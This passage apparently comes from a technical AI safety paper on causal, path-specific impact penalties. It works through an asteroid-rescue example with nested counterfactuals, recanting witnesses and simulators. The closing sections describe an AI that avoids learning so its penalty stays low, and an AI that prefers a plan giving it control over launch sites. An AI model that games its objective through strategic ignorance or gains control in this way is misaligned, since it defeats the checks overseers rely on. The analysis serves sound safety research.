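The action does have an effect in the pair of models that Avin and colleagues use, which answers the possible objection that the AI has no effect on L in the plain model. In both models, the action lowers the chance that R is 1 from 2/3 to 1/3. It changes R in every case in the first model, but in only a third of cases in the second. The chance that the outcome is 1 along the chosen paths is then 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second, though the two models give the same results in every experiment.

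The witness doesn't affect every penalty. The controlled direct effect at T = 1 uses L under only one plan at a time, so experiments could determine it in principle. That is another reason to prefer it to the total direct effect when the rescue may fail. If the rescue is certain to work, T is 1 on every planet, so the two effects are equal and the witness affects neither. The witness matters again if T records the asteroid's path, which may vary with the launch site.

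Even a penalty based on the controlled direct effect can be computed from experiments only if it compares averages. With T set to 1, Y averages 1/2 in both models whether the AI acts or idles, so this penalty is 0. But in the reversed model, acting changes Y on every planet, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A penalty on planet-by-planet changes would be 0 in the plain model and 1 in the reversed one, and the designers could not determine by experiment which penalty to apply.

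Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, because the effects along different paths add up. The asteroid example isn't linear, because L and T interact. Control over launch sites matters to people only if the asteroid hasn't killed them.

### Simulators and split actions

A modeler who knows the structural equations can calculate quantities that experiments can't reveal. They run a simulation with the AI idle and record L, then run it again with the same background factors but with the AI following its plan, and record T. They then compute Y from the two recorded values. Farquhar and colleagues point out that simulated environments can satisfy the independence assumptions this requires.

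However, the modeler must know how the mechanism works internally. A simulator could match every experiment and still use the plain model when the reversed one is correct. People know the equations of a video game because they wrote them, but nobody has such equations for a planet.

A poor simulator does less harm to a path-specific objective than to a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues note that even inaccurate natural values remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate variable. A penalty, however, depends on an accurate reference value. If that value is 60 when it should be 100, the penalty is 40 for the clean plan and zero for the network plan.

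Robins and two coauthors proposed another way to give nested counterfactuals a testable meaning, by splitting the action into parts that someone could control separately. In the asteroid example, A would be split into a deflection part, which affects the world only through T, and a second part containing everything else the AI does. Ordinarily both parts are on or both are off. The reference world results from switching on only the deflection part, which engineers could do.

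If both parts share launch sites, the split fails because L still has to take two values. Designers could remove the witness by giving the deflection part its own launch sites and making those sites unusable for anything else. L would then become two variables, one leading to T and one leading to Y. The deflection part would still need to have no other side effects, but a real rocket program closes roads, employs people and drops debris.

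Engineers could rehearse the deflection part on a harmless asteroid, which would show whether it works and what debris it leaves. The rehearsal wouldn't show how a planet develops in the fifty years after it escapes its expected destruction. Splitting the action can therefore solve the witness problem, but it doesn't supply the missing data for Y(idle, 1).

### Replacing the witness with a random draw

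Some researchers redefine path-specific effects so that they can be computed from ordinary data. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, separate the information that travels along each arrow from the way each variable processes it. Their path intervention sends the new value of the action along one chosen path and lets all other information travel as usual. The variables on the chosen path also get an independent copy of their background factors. Gong and Zhu prove that the resulting distribution is always identifiable, even with a recanting witness.

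In the coin example, sending "act" along A → L → T → Y gives T a new coin flip, unrelated to the L that reaches Y directly. Y is then 1 half the time in both models. The method gives one answer where the original question had two because it discards the relation between L under acting and L under idling. In the asteroid case, this means the asteroid responds to launch sites on a different, statistically similar planet.

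Gong and Zhu find it odd that an effect should seem identifiable when the modeler leaves the witness out of the graph but not when the modeler includes it, since more information ought to help. But leaving out the witness, L, does not help here. The coin flip behind L influences both T and Y, so without L in the graph the coin flip becomes a hidden common cause, and the guarantee from Avin and colleagues no longer applies.

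*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related method that replaces the witness on one path with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the values the witness takes in similar individuals. If a path carries no effect for anyone, its twin effect is zero, so a nonzero result is evidence that the path is active. A zero result does not show that the path is inactive. In the coin example with a twin, Y averages 1/2 whether T responds to acting or to idling, so the twin effect through T is 0 in both models, while the effect it stands in for is 0 in the plain model and 1 in the reversed one.

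Le and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect in 320 simulated settings. They report opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and different rankings of the paths in 15% to 56%. Rankings disagreed more often as the correlation between the witness's two counterfactual values became more negative. That correlation is 1 in the plain model and −1 in the reversed model, and it can't be determined from data. A measurable quantity that signals the presence of a witness did not predict the disagreements, although Le and colleagues had hoped it would.

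For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, they also derive limits on how far the twin effect can be from the original. These limits are useful in some of their examples, but not in the coin example. The same data fit both coin models, so any valid limit has to allow a gap of 1, the largest possible.

A cautious designer might use such limits to apply the largest penalty consistent with the evidence. But in the asteroid example, without any data, Y(idle, 1) could be anything from 0 to 100. The largest possible penalty is then 100 for the clean plan, if the reference value is 0, and 60 for the network plan. An ordinary impact penalty gives the same numbers, so the AI again prefers the network plan.

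Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, deal with a witness that researchers can't observe at all. If nobody knew how much control the AI had over launch sites, for instance, they might use two proxies, such as shipping records and satellite photographs. The method needs several conditions:

- Every combination of mediator values has some chance of occurring under each action.
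- Cross-world independence holds for the path in question.
- Each proxy is related to the other variables only in specified ways.
- The proxies vary enough to reflect all the variation in the witness. If the witness has five possible values, each proxy needs at least five.

Wu and colleagues reject random draws for the witness because separate draws would break the correlation within an individual. They avoid the contradiction by estimating only the effect that goes from the action to the later mediator without passing through the witness. In the asteroid graph, this would be the AI's effect on the threat that doesn't depend on launch sites. Rockets need launch sites, so this narrower effect would leave out most or all of the rescue.

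These statistical methods also estimate averages from many individuals, both treated and untreated, whereas a one-off catastrophe involves only one planet. And if the asteroid always hits when the AI is idle, T = 1 has zero probability under idling, which violates the first condition on the list. The methods could help with smaller, recurring threats, such as wildfires that an AI fights in some districts but not in others, if fires in the other districts sometimes go out by themselves.

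### When the AI supplies the model

For a threat that nobody has faced before, the best simulator available may be the AI's own world model, which it uses to predict the results of its plans. Armstrong and Levinstein's R already depends on the AI's predictions. But training that rewards only accurate prediction can't favor the reversed model over the plain one, because both predict every experiment equally well.

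An error in the graph can cause the penalty to exempt harm that it should count. Suppose that in all the AI's data, control networks appear when and only when a rescue succeeds. The AI's model might then contain the path T → N → Y, as if removing the threat produced the network. Setting T to 1 with the AI idle would put a network into the reference world, so Y(idle, 1) would be 60 and the penalty for the network plan would be 0. If the model lacked the arrow L → Y, the penalty would leave out the harm from the AI's control over launch sites. Either error could leave the AI just as good at deflecting asteroids, so nobody would notice the error from its performance.

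Chaotic systems cause a different problem. Even closing a road eventually changes the weather completely, so a planet-by-planet penalty on the weather is near its maximum for every plan. Deliberately causing a hurricane adds almost nothing to the penalty, which therefore no longer influences what the AI chooses.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only the changes that the AI can predict, which helps at first. Closing a road doesn't change the AI's estimate of the chance of a hurricane, while deliberately causing one raises it to 100%. But as the AI's predictions improve, it can foresee more of its accidental effects, and the penalty for ordinary plans rises toward the maximum again. The problem might not appear in early tests, when the AI's model is coarse and most of its actions seem to leave most of the world unchanged.

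The penalty also changes whenever the AI revises its model, which can give it a reason not to learn. Suppose the AI thinks a network is equally likely to raise Y by 40 points or to lower it by 40. The average change is 0, so a penalty on the difference in averages is also 0. If the AI investigated and found out which is true, the penalty would be 40 either way. It therefore does better under its objective by building the network without investigating.

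Designers could calculate the penalty with a separate model that stays fixed while the AI plans. They could also keep several models that fit the evidence equally well and reject any plan that has a large penalty under at least one of them. If the models included Y = 60T and Y = 100T − 40NT, this check would reject the network plan, which has a penalty of 40 under the second model, and accept the clean plan, which has no penalty under either. But adding more models makes it more likely that the clean plan will have a penalty under one of them too. A fixed model also goes out of date during a long mission. If the AI invents a device that the model has no variable for, the model assigns that device no effect.
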